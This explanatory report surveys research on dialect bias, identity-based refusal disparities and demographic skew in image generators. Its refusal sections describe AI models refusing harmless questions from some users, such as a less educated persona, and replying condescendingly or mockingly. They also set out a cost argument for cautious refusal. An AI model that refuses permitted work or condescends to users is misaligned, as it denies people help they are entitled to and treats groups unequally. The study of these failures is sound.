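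De Timmerman and colleagues found a similar tendency towards SAE in newer commercial models. They asked the models to write the next turn in each interview excerpt but didn't mention dialect. At least one of the five AAE features appeared in 14% of the real next turns, compared with 7.5% of the turns written by GPT-4.1 mini and 5.0% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning. There were only 100 real turns, so the true human rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 22%. The models also received a standard English summary of what to say, which may have influenced their wording. Still, reasoning made Gemini better at finding AAE features without making it use them more.

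### Steering a model towards AAE

The silent-correction study also tests **activation steering**, a remedy that changes a model's internal calculations as it generates text but leaves its trained weights unchanged. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each producing a list of numbers called activations. Steering has three steps.

First, the researchers find a direction that separates the two varieties. They give the model 7,000 pairs of openings and record the activations at the last token of each. For every layer, they subtract the SAE activations from the AAE activations and average the differences:

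*d* = (1/*n*) · Σ ( *h*(AAE text *i*) − *h*(SAE text *i*) )

Here *h* is the list of activations and *n* is the number of pairs. Dividing *d* by its length gives a direction *v* of length 1. If a layer had only two activations and the average difference *d* was (3, 4), its length would be 5 and *v* would be (0.6, 0.8). Differences in subject mostly cancel out because both texts in a pair say the same thing, but the direction can still include differences in spelling and formality.

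Second, they find the layers that most help the model match the dialect. In 1,200 other sentences, they add random noise to the words that carry AAE features, then restore the original activations one layer at a time. A layer helps if restoring it makes the AAE ending more likely again. They select the four layers with the largest effect and give each a weight *w* proportional to its effect, with the weights adding up to 1.

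Third, they add the direction to those four layers at every token:

*h*′ = *h* + β · *w* · *v*

The setting β controls the strength. Using β = 0.6 and a weight of 0.5 would add (0.18, 0.24) to the activations of the layer in the example. The researchers chose β for each model on 1,000 pairs and measured the result on 2,000 other pairs. The table shows how often a model chose the AAE ending after an AAE opening.

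| Model | Unchanged | Prompt with examples | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.5% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 36.3% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 43.8% | 51.6% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9% | 48.4% | 51.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% | 65.4% |

Steering raised the rate by 18 to 24 points, compared with 5 to 10 for a prompt with examples and 6 to 12 for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than full fine-tuning. When a text opened in SAE, the models still chose SAE about as often as before. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics changed by no more than the margin of error.

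The comparison between methods is more reliable than the individual percentages. Before steering, Gemma 3 chose AAE in 42.9% of these 2,000 cases but in 63.4% of the full collection, a far larger difference than chance would produce if the 2,000 were a random sample. Every method in the table used the same pairs, so this mismatch should not favour one method over another.

Three native AAE speakers also compared endings for 200 tweets without knowing which ones came from the steered model. They judged the steered ending a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the ordinary one in 9.8%. They found exaggerated AAE less often in the steered endings (5.1%) than in the ordinary ones (35.2%). However, all three were members of the research team, and outside readers might have judged the steered endings less favourably.

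### How reward models push towards SAE

Later training may have strengthened the preference that steering works against. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models, which score answers during preference training. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and converted them into African American English using grammar and spelling rules. They then checked how often each reward model scored the better answer higher.

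All 17 reward models were less accurate in African American English (AAE) than in Standard American English (SAE), by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. The largest drop was 7 points, from 82% to 75%. Given the SAE prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a PIN. Given the AAE version, "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the answer with the PIN higher. A chatbot trained on such scores could learn to behave less reliably towards people who write in AAE.

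The researchers also compared the scores for the same answer in both varieties. All 17 reward models scored SAE higher on the converted texts. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models favoured SAE, nine favoured AAE and two showed no significant difference. Flaws in the conversion may therefore explain some of the apparent preference for SAE. But the human-written texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, which reward models do not normally score, so this comparison is not conclusive.

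When the prompt itself was in AAE, all 17 reward models still scored an SAE answer above an AAE one. Suppose a model would answer an AAE prompt in AAE 30% of the time and in SAE the rest. If the SAE answer scores 0.1 higher, and the penalty for moving away from the original model is 0.1 as in the earlier example, preference training would cut the share of AAE answers to about 14%. The size of the effect in real products is unknown, because Mire and colleagues did not train a chatbot with these reward models and this test also used converted text.

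### Should a model answer in the user's dialect?

The case for using African American English (AAE) is strongest when a model edits or continues a person's own writing. If someone writing in AAE asks for help finishing a message to a cousin, an ending in Standard American English changes how the sender sounds. The silent-correction study cites interviews and surveys from 2025 in which Black users found such corrections hurtful and wanted to choose when a model used AAE.

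In a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues, cited by Mire and colleagues, AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used SAE. De Timmerman and colleagues write that the ratings fell further as the chatbot used more AAE features. They also cite research by Basoah and colleagues, in which Black users of writing tools felt alienated both when a tool failed to recognise AAE and when it tried to imitate it.

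Poor imitation may explain some of this dislike. In 2024, Fleisig and colleagues found that when ChatGPT's models were told to match a user's variety of English, their replies were more stereotyped and showed less understanding of what the user had written. Those models are old, but Dunlap and McCoy found similar problems in three small models in 2026. When prompted to write tweets in AAE, Llama 3 8B used "ain't" about 3.6 times as often as people did, but the habitual "be" a tenth as often. When prompted to give an interview as an African American, the models often invented a childhood of poverty, absent fathers and street violence, although the prompt mentioned none of these.

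If speakers mainly object to poor quality, better models should make dialect replies more welcome. But some speakers may object to a company's product using their dialect, however well it does so. Dunlap and McCoy raise the concern that companies could profit from Black speech without credit or payment. The steering study can't show which objection is the main one, because its speakers judged how well a model continued a tweet, not whether they wanted a chatbot to talk to them in their dialect.

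People also disagree about whether users should have to ask for replies in their dialect. De Timmerman and colleagues want models to adapt without being asked, because having to ask burdens people whom the systems already serve less well. But the model would then have to guess a user's dialect, often from a few words. It could mistake a white Southerner who writes "ain't" and "y'all" for a speaker of AAE, and a wrong guess could come across as mockery. A saved setting would avoid the guess, and users would have to choose only once. A model could also understand a question in AAE and answer it accurately in SAE, so developers can improve comprehension without first deciding which dialect the model should reply in.

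## Who gets refused, and which groups do refusals protect?

Refusals can be unfair in two ways, and researchers have found both. A model may refuse a harmless request from one user but grant it to another, or it may refuse to write abuse about one group but write the same abuse about another. How much a user's identity affects refusals depends largely on the model, and several models hardly refuse anyone.

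### How identity words become triggers

Developers teach models to refuse mainly by training them on harmful requests paired with refusals, then using preference training to reward similar replies. Some also run a separate classifier that blocks unsafe requests or answers. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) point out in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* that both safeguards need access to the whole conversation, because people can disguise a harmful request by setting up a role-play first. Anything users have revealed about themselves can therefore affect whether they are refused.

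Training a model to refuse harmful requests can unintentionally teach it to refuse harmless ones too. Suppose 90 of the 100 training requests that mention Muslims are hateful. The model can learn that the word "Muslim" itself predicts a refusal, although most people who use the word mean no harm. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) calls the harmless wording left after removing the harmful words from such a request a "refusal trigger". In the models' internal representations, harmless requests that were refused were closer to these triggers than those that were accepted.

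A word-based filter makes the same mistake more directly, as C4's blocklist did when it removed ordinary pages about gay people. Hasan and Biswas (2026) found similar errors when they audited 21 open models for *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. Llama 3 8B declined to respond to a message that included the sentence "I love my people and I am proud to be Jewish" because its reply might seem discriminatory. The later Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos, its two highest rates. Requests involving majority groups can be refused too, as when Google's Gemini declined to draw white people in 2024.

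### Politics, age and football teams

Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. Each conversation began with a short introduction in which the user mentioned, for example, an age, an ethnicity or a political allegiance. The user then asked for a political argument or for information that OpenAI's rules restricted. The clearest effect came from politics:

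| User's stated politics | Right-leaning requests refused | Left-leaning requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 44% | 68% |
| Liberal | 76% | 40% |

The model refused much less often when asked to argue for a position that the user probably already held. Details that only hinted at a user's politics also affected refusals. The more conservative an American football team's real fans were, the more the model's refusals for fans of that team tended to resemble its refusals for declared conservatives (correlation 0.42). Los Angeles Chargers fans were refused most often for every type of request, between 5 and 10 points more than Philadelphia Eagles fans.

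When users asked for restricted information, GPT-3.5 refused women more often than men, and younger users more often than the oldest group. It refused Asian American users more often than other ethnic groups for every type of request. These results are less certain than the political ones. ChatGPT wrote only five introductions for each group, and a second set written for the same ethnic group could produce a significantly different refusal rate for restricted information. Some of the ethnic gap may therefore come from details in the introductions, such as a hobby or a job. Also, only the women's introductions mentioned the user's sex.

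The researchers kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some users and granted to others. This made differences easier to find, but it means the high percentages also don't show how often people encounter them in ordinary use.

### Less schooling and less English

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 ordinary questions with known answers, 1,000 about science and 817 about common misconceptions. One biography introduced a neuroscientist from Boston. Another introduced Alexei, from a small Russian village, who wrote in broken English that he had little schooling. The table shows the percentage of questions each model refused.

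| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| American, more educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| American, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

*Study*, a news article about the work from the MIT Center for Constructive Communication, reports that the models refused these users more often, but in the figures only Claude did. Claude's refusal rate tripled when the user was both foreign and less educated, and did not rise when the user was only one of these.

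Some of the refusals withheld basic knowledge. Claude refused to tell a less educated Russian user which type of bomb releases much of its energy as heat, saying it was not comfortable discussing bombs and suggesting they talk about fishing instead. It answered the same question correctly when the prompt included no user biography. It also declined to tell such a user when in the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs.

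The researchers judged 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. In some replies, Claude imitated broken English or mentioned "my village", so it may have treated the biography partly as a role to play. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it chose none of the listed answers, so a few mocking replies may have contained the right answer, as one published example does ("Bar graph is right answer").

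All three models gave less accurate answers to less educated users on the questions about misconceptions, and Claude's accuracy dropped the most. In a test with biographies that differed only in education and country, Claude answered 94.8% of the science questions correctly for a highly educated Iranian but 69.3% for a less educated one. For American users, the figures were 94.1% and 91.7%. GPT-4 scored between 95.4% and 96.2% for all four types of user. Refusals counted as incorrect answers, so Claude's lower scores include both refusals and mistakes.

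Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that preference training may have taught Claude to withhold an answer from someone it might mislead, but they did not test this. They also acknowledge that their biographies, most of them written by a language model, were caricatures and may have exaggerated the effect. Few people introduce themselves like Alexei before asking about science. But products such as ChatGPT can remember facts about a user from earlier conversations, so a real user's background could affect an answer even if the user doesn't mention it again.

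In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) found that the least fluent requests still received substantially worse answers than the most fluent ones. They gave 34 open models about 191,000 versions of real requests for writing help, in more and less fluent English. The models did not copy spelling mistakes, but their replies did reflect the vocabulary and organisation of the request.

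### Fifteen personas and sixteen models

Differences between models can be far larger than differences between groups. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, tested 16 open models with 15 personas, such as "a Black person" and "a Muslim person". The persona was not the user. The prompt asked how such a person would judge a text, for example whether a Muslim person would find it offensive. There were three tasks: rating offensiveness, rating politeness, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. These seven models show the range of refusals, averaged over all the personas:

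| Model | Sentence logic | Politeness | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 12.6% | 35.7% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.1% | 1.6% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 0.2% | 11.9% | 17.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1% | 7.7% | 13.2% |

The choice of model explained the most variation in refusals, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused less than older ones, but Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma models.

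Although the persona ranked third, its effect was not small. The researchers also fitted a statistical model that estimates each factor's effect with the others held constant. Its coefficients imply that the odds of a refusal were about 64 times as high for the offensiveness task as for sentence logic, and about 13 times as high for a Black persona as for a man. But the second ratio makes little practical difference for a model that almost never refuses.

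Averaged over models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7% for Black personas, 12.3% for White ones, about 8% for Muslim and transgender ones, and 4.3% for men. Because the White persona had the second-highest rate, the models seem to have reacted to any mention of race, not only to minority groups.

Some of these refusals are also defensible, because Black people don't all agree about what is offensive and a model could reasonably decline to give one answer on their behalf. But the same is true of White people and of men, so this reasoning can't justify the differences between personas. Many models declined most often when the prompt left them free to explain. Llama 3 8B refused 54.6% of those offensiveness prompts, more than twice its overall rate.

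*Behavioral Coherence* (2025) describes another role-playing test, in which Llama 3.1 8B had to answer a survey about abortion as different women. It refused for 8.1% of the White personas and 75.0% of those whose race was "Other". The overall refusal rate was only about 9%, so the "Other" group must have been small. A researcher who used the remaining answers would have lost most of that group and might not have noticed.

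Models that describe photographs differ in the same way. *VISTA* (2026) compared six of them on pictures of people from five groups. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time when the picture showed an Asian person and 35.4% when it showed a Black person. Phi-3.5-Vision's refusal rate ranged from 49.1% for Middle Eastern people to 64.7% for Asian people. The other four models refused no more than 2.2% of the time for any group.

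### Stating an identity or writing in dialect

Users can reveal their identity by stating it or by writing in a dialect, and Haq and Saldías (2026) compared the two in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They had two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, complete the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences on subjects such as religion and politics. Some prompts included a biography ("I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive"), while others had no biography but phrased the instruction in African American English (AAE) or in Singlish, an informal English of Singapore. Qwen never refused, so the refusal rates below are all Gemma's.

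| How the prompt signalled identity | Refused |
|---|---|
| Biography: Black | 28.9% |
| Biography: White | 20.7% |
| Biography: Singaporean | 18.8% |
| Instruction in AAE | 5.4% |
| Instruction in standard English, no biography | 4.5% |
| Instruction in Singlish | 0.8% |

Stating a Black identity increased Gemma's refusals by 24.4 points compared with giving no biography. Most of that increase was not specific to race, because a White biography increased refusals by 16.2 points, leaving a difference of 8.2 points between the two. Every biography also mentioned a job in sales, and the mismatch between that job and a request to finish a sentence about anarchism may have contributed to the refusals.

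Haq and Saldías emphasise that Gemma refused users who wrote in dialect much less often than users who stated their identity. Compared with standard English prompts that stated no identity, however, only Singlish lowered the refusal rate. The rate for African American English was 0.9 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

Nearly 98% of these refusals were requests for clarification, such as for the full prompt. Gemma declined outright only 38 times in 13,206 replies, most often for the White biography. Having to explain a request again is a much smaller burden than being turned away, but it is still unequal treatment, since Gemma often completed a sentence for one user and replied to another with a request for more information about the same sentence.

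Dialect users received slightly more negative content. The researchers automatically scored how negatively each text portrays people, from 0 to 1, and subtracted the score of the original Wikipedia text. Compared with standard English without a biography, this difference was 0.006 higher for AAE and 0.016 higher for Singlish. It was lower for users who said they were Black or Singaporean than for users who said they were White, which suggests that Gemma and Qwen softened their answers when the prompt named a minority.

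A more negative answer isn't necessarily worse. An accurate sentence about a politician's conviction is negative, and people who get a vaguer version lose information. The published examples don't settle whether the more negative answers are worse. One blunt reply that Haq and Saldías quote as an answer to a dialect user appears in their appendix as an answer to the standard English prompt.

The dialect was also scripted, and not by native speakers. Every AAE prompt used the same instruction, "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this" followed by a request for one sentence, while the sentence to complete stayed in standard English. The result may therefore reflect that wording, and a test with many requests written by native speakers could come out differently.

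### When is a two-point gap real?

Suppose a model refuses 4% of 1,000 harmless requests from one group and 6% of 1,000 from another. The gap is 2 points, and its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.04 × 0.96/1,000 + 0.06 × 0.94/1,000) ≈ 0.0097

or about 1 point. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.9 points, so the test provides some evidence of a difference but says little about its size. Quadrupling the number of requests would halve the standard error.

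This evidence is weaker if the researchers compared many groups. Fifteen groups form 105 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about five of those pairs would show a significant gap by chance even if the model treated everyone alike.

Sending the same 1,000 requests for both groups can make the test more precise. If the model refuses 40 of them for both groups and another 20 only for the second group, the gap is still 2 points, but the standard error falls to about 0.4 points because only 20 answers differ between the groups, all in the same direction. If the model refuses 40 requests for the first group and a different 60 for the second, the standard error stays at about 1 point.

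As with job callbacks, a small gap in refusal rates can matter. If a model refused 4% of requests from one group and 6% from another, the gap would be only 2 percentage points, but the second group would be refused 50% more often.

Small tests can also miss rare refusals. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) found no refusals in 450 answers to mental-health questions, with 150 answers each for users who said they were straight, users who said they were LGBTQIA+ and users who said neither. This is reassuring, but a model that refused 1% of the time would still have about a 22% chance of producing no refusals in 150 independent answers.

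A much larger study, *CompAIssionate Other* (November 2026), supports the result. Goel, Nguyen and colleagues added a sentence such as "I'm gay", "I'm White" or "I'm a teacher" to posts by people in distress, and collected more than 40,000 replies from each of six models. For posts that expressed suicidal thoughts, refusals and referrals to crisis services differed relatively little between majority and minority identities.

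Several models also treated minority users differently in a way that a count of refusals would not show. They more often blamed the user's distress on hardship connected with a minority identity, even when the user had not linked the two. For example, someone who mentions being gay while describing stress at work might get a sympathetic reply about prejudice.

### Equal refusal rates can hide unfairness

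Comparing overall refusal rates works only if the groups' requests are equally risky. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests about each of two groups, refuses every harmful one, and ends up with the same overall refusal rate for both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, all refused | 50 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 950 | 900 |
| Harmless requests refused | 50 | 0 |
| Overall refusal rate | 10% | 10% |
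| False refusal rate | 5.3% | 0% |

The overall refusal rates are equal, but the model refuses some harmless requests about group A and none about group B. Treating both groups alike can also produce different overall rates. If the model refused every harmful request and 2% of the harmless ones for both groups, its overall rates would be 6.9% for group A and 11.8% for group B.

Hasan and Biswas correct for this by calculating what each group's refusal rate would be if all groups had the same mix of harmful and harmless requests:

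adjusted rate = P(refusal | group, harmless) · P(harmless) + P(refusal | group, harmful) · P(harmful)

In the table, 7.5% of all 2,000 requests are harmful. If both groups had that mix, group A's rate would be 0.053 × 0.925 + 1 × 0.075, or about 12.4%, and group B's would be 7.5%. The two rates were equal before this correction. In the audit itself, the correction changed some groups' rates by up to 1.2 points for Llama 3 8B and 2.2 points for Teuken, a European model.

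The correction has limits because "harmful" requests vary greatly in seriousness. It is usually clearer to report false refusals and answers to harmful requests separately for each group. Some fairness benchmarks do neither and count every refusal as a fair answer.

### Abuse aimed at different groups

Refusing a harmful request protects the people the request targets. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether refusals protect different groups equally. They wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as one for an essay on why a group should not hold important jobs, and made 41 versions of each, changing only the group named. They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

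| Attribute | Refused most often | Refused least often |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and gender identity | Transgender men and women, except in GPT-4o | Men and women |
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians and French people |
| Religion | Jews and Muslims | Taoists, then atheists and Christians |
| Sexual orientation | Varied by model | Heterosexual people |

The differences were statistically significant for every model and attribute except sex or gender identity in GPT-4o. The researchers also tested 24 combinations of groups, such as Mexican men, to see whether a less protected identity weakened the protection of a more protected one. When a request combined the two, the refusal rate was usually close to that of the more protected group.

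The models refused most of the requests for every group. Llama complied about twice as often as the others. Turning Gemini's adjustable safety filter off made little difference compared with setting it to block only content very likely to be unsafe.

The results for outright refusals are more reliable than those for partial ones, in which a model writes the abuse but adds a disclaimer. A keyword search identified some refusals, and language models sorted the remaining replies. The final labels for outright refusals agreed closely with those of two human readers, but partial refusals were often confused with full compliance. Khorramrouz and Levy also ran each prompt only once and did not measure how severe the abuse was.

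These models mostly gave more protection to groups that have long faced prejudice, the reverse of the usual concern about bias. Other work finds that less visible groups get less protection.

Some inequality in refusals can be defended. A joke about Canadians rarely does as much damage as a joke about a group that faces violence, and a model can reasonably take that difference into account. But this doesn't justify unequal refusals for every template. One was a request for a blog post claiming that a group is unworthy of education and healthcare, which a model should decline to write about any group. The most likely explanation for the inequality is that training examples contain more abuse of some groups than of others, so models learn to recognise the target better than the abuse. Khorramrouz and Levy did not examine the training data, so this is a guess.

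### Why developers accept false refusals

Developers have good reasons to be cautious. A model can't verify who is asking or why, and one dangerous answer can do far more damage than one unnecessary refusal. If *p* is the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the cost of answering a harmful request and *C* the cost of refusing a harmless one, refusing costs less on average when

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*)

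If a harmful answer is 99 times as bad as a false refusal, the model should refuse any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. Most of the requests it refuses near that threshold will be harmless, but it has to refuse them to prevent the rare serious harm.

A low threshold also makes small biases matter more. Suppose a request has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, but the model has learned to associate a group's name with danger and estimates the chance at 2%. If the threshold lies between those two figures, the model will refuse a request it should have answered. With a threshold of 50%, the same error would not change the decision. The formula also doesn't account for who is wrongly refused. If the false refusals fall mainly on people asking about their own religion or health, a developer who counts only the total will underestimate the harm.

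Caution doesn't always require many false refusals. Hasan and Biswas measured both kinds of error with requests that were either harmful or only looked harmful:

| Model | Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |
| Airavata 7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |

Llama and DeepSeek fit the idea of a trade-off between false refusals and unsafe answers, but Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata, a Hindi model, did badly on both. Across all 21 models, the two error rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). A developer can therefore reduce false refusals without necessarily making a model less safe. The false refusal figures are more reliable than the safety figures, because the two language models used to grade the answers gave largely matching labels for refusals but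 often gave different labels for safety.

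## Whom do image generators draw when the prompt does not say?

When a prompt does not specify a person's sex or race, most image generators draw one kind of person most of the time. The kind depends on the generator and the wording. For most occupations they draw mainly men, but for "nurse" they draw almost only women. In a January 2026 test with prompts such as "a person", a Google model drew women 94% of the time and an OpenAI model drew men 71% of the time. Labelling software classed about 96% of the people in both models' images as white.

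### How an audit works

An auditor writes prompts that don't mention sex, race or age and sends each one to the image generator many times. The auditor then labels the apparent sex, race, skin tone or age of each person in the images and compares each group's share with a baseline.

With 100 images of an occupation, a measured share near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. With 20 images, the margin is about 22 points. An audit with one image for each of many jobs can therefore measure a generator's overall tendency, but not how it draws people in a particular job, such as surgeons.

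The prompt also has to produce one person with a visible face. In early trials for *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) found that "a surgeon" often produced a group, so they asked for "a portrait of a surgeon" instead.

Comparing several racial groups with a baseline at once requires a measure that covers all of them. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, use the total variation distance:

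distance = ½ · Σ | P(*x*) − Q(*x*) |

Here P(*x*) is group *x*'s share of the images and Q(*x*) is its share of the baseline. Suppose a city is 60% white, 20% Black, 10% Asian and 10% Hispanic, and a generator prompted for people from that city draws 80%, 5%, 10% and 5%. The differences are 20, 15, 0 and 5 points. Half their sum is 20 points, so the distance is 0.20. To match the city, 20% of the images would have to show someone from a different group. Even a perfectly matched generator would have a distance of about 0.06 on 100 images by chance, so a distance that small is weak evidence of a mismatch.

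### Labelling people who do not exist

A generated person has no identity to check, so a label records only how the person looks to the labeller. In large audits the labeller is usually another model, which can have its own biases.

Researchers test a labelling model by comparing its labels with people's. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of images on which two labellers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% and chance would give 40%, kappa is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

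In a study by Mucher and colleagues, two researchers and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the race of people in 300 images. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.786 between the two researchers and averaged 0.715 between each of them and Gemini. Agreement about who looked Hispanic was only 0.463 on a related scale, and Gemini often chose "Hispanic" for people the researchers had labelled white. "Hispanic" describes a person's origins, not a physical type, so no labeller could apply it reliably to a face.

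Sex is easier to label, but errors still affect the results. Suppose a generator draws 10% women and the labeller gets 4% of each sex wrong. The measured share of women will be 0.10 × 0.96 + 0.90 × 0.04, or about 13%. Equal error rates like these move the measured share towards 50% and hide part of the skew. A labelling model may also rely on the setting, for example by classing a blurred figure in a garage as a man, so some auditors remove the background first.

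Rating skin tone avoids having to judge a person's race. Many studies use the Monk scale, which has ten tones from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). In *Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026), GPT-5 mini and 60 people recruited at a Munich university rated photographs of real people whose skin tones were known. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.93 steps on average and the human raters by 1.46, perhaps because the photographs varied in lighting. The test did not include generated faces, on which the model's accuracy may differ.

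Even a correct count of the people shown in generated images may not match what users regard as bias. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) collected people's ratings of images from five generators, including DALL·E 3 and Midjourney 6.1, and found that standard bias measures only partly agreed with those ratings.

### The audits of 2023

Three early audits drew wide attention to the problem, but they tested models that are now several generations old. Bianchi and colleagues generated 100 images for each of ten prompts and found that DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion followed old occupational stereotypes rather than the current workforce. Luccioni and colleagues generated 30 images for each of 146 prompts and found that they mostly showed men and white people. For Bloomberg, Nicoletti and Bass generated 300 images for each of 14 prompts and had people judge the skin tones.

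### Thirteen commercial models

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 commercial models in July 2025, using the same 75 prompts for each. A third of the prompts described jobs that men usually do, a third jobs that women usually do, and the rest jobs not strongly associated with either. A language model judged whether each of the 965 resulting images showed a man, and a person who checked 140 of them agreed with its judgment on 135.

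| Type of job | Men in the US workforce | Men in the workforce worldwide | Men in the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually done by men | 81.1% | 84.5% | 93.0% |
| No strong association | 49.8% | 52.8% | 68.3% |
| Usually done by women | 17.0% | 19.7% | 22.5% |

Contreras concludes that the models amplify occupational stereotypes. The table supports this for jobs done mostly by men, but not for jobs done mostly by women, where the images contained slightly more men than the workforce does. A general tilt towards men fits all three rows better. The workforce figures are approximate, because Contreras had four language models look them up and took the median.

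The models differed widely. Men appeared in 73.3% of the images from Recraft V3, 69.3% from Grok 2, 66.7% from GPT Image 1, 52.0% from Imagen 4 and 46.7% from Runway's Gen-4. Men's share of the US workforce averages about 49% across all the jobs, so Imagen 4 and Gen-4 were close to both an equal split and the workforce average. With only 75 images per model, each percentage has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the ranking of models with similar percentages is unreliable.

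A model can draw men in about half of its images overall and still follow stereotypes. For example, a model that drew only men as mechanics and only women as nurses would reach 50% if it received equal numbers of both prompts. Refusals can also distort the figure. Amazon's Titan model refused nine prompts, mostly about people in authority, and drew men in 48.5% of the rest. If it had drawn a man for all nine, the share would have been 54.7%.

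### Three thousand nurses

Vandewiele and colleagues tested fewer jobs in more depth. They ran six open-weight models on their own computers, where no company could alter the prompts, and generated 100 images with each model for every combination of five hospital jobs and five wordings. The prompts asked for a "portrait", either with no adjective or with "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral". They labelled the sex of the people in all 15,000 images by hand. The table gives the share of men, averaged over the five wordings.

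| Model | Surgeon | Cardiologist | Hospital director | Paramedic | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 100% | 93% | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 100% | 96% | 43% | 93% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 97% | 93% | 82% | 63% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 92% | 92% | 85% | 67% | 0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 23% | 73% | 17% | 9% | 0% |

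All 3,000 nurses in the generated images were women. About 13% of registered nurses in the United States are men, so images that matched the US workforce would have included about 390 men.

FLUX.1-dev was the only model that drew surgeons mostly as women. Women made up 77% of its surgeons and 0 to 8% of the other models', compared with about 22% of actual US surgeons, so FLUX.1-dev was the furthest from the workforce. In Contreras's study, the same developer's commercial models, FLUX1.1 [pro] and its Ultra version, drew men in 69.3% of images. The two studies used different prompts, but the difference in results is a reason not to judge one version of a model by another.

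Changing one adjective in the prompt could change how often a model drew men. When asked for a "corporate" portrait of a surgeon, FLUX.1-dev drew a man 67% of the time, compared with 5% for a "beautiful" portrait. Qwen-Image drew only male surgeons, whatever the adjective.

### Four generations of Stable Diffusion

Newer versions of a model are not always less skewed. *Newer Is Not Fairer* compares four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 jobs, with 100 images per job and model. The share of men was 77.0% for version 1.5, 77.3% for 2.1, 81.0% for XL and 70.1% for 3 Medium. Even for the 10 jobs that women usually do, 57.6% of the images showed men.

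The average for 3 Medium hides changes in both directions. Men made up 45% of both the teachers and the social workers the model drew, compared with more than 70% in the earlier versions. But the share of men among pilots rose from between 80 and 88% to 98%. The share of people classed as white rose from 56.7% in version 1.5 to 62.0% in 3 Medium.

The study also includes 100 images from OpenAI's GPT Image 1 for five strongly stereotyped jobs. Men appeared in 68.5% of them, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models. The researchers call the difference small because the effect size is low, but their measure of effect size falls when one group is much larger than the other, as it is here. A gap of 16 percentage points would be noticeable to users, although 20 images per job is too few to say much about any single job.

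### "A person", "someone" and "a human being"

Prompts that name no occupation remove one obvious source of stereotypes. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) sent four such prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 in January 2026, generated 400 images per prompt with each model, and used software to label the people in them.

| Prompt | Women, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Women, GPT Image 1.5 |
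|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
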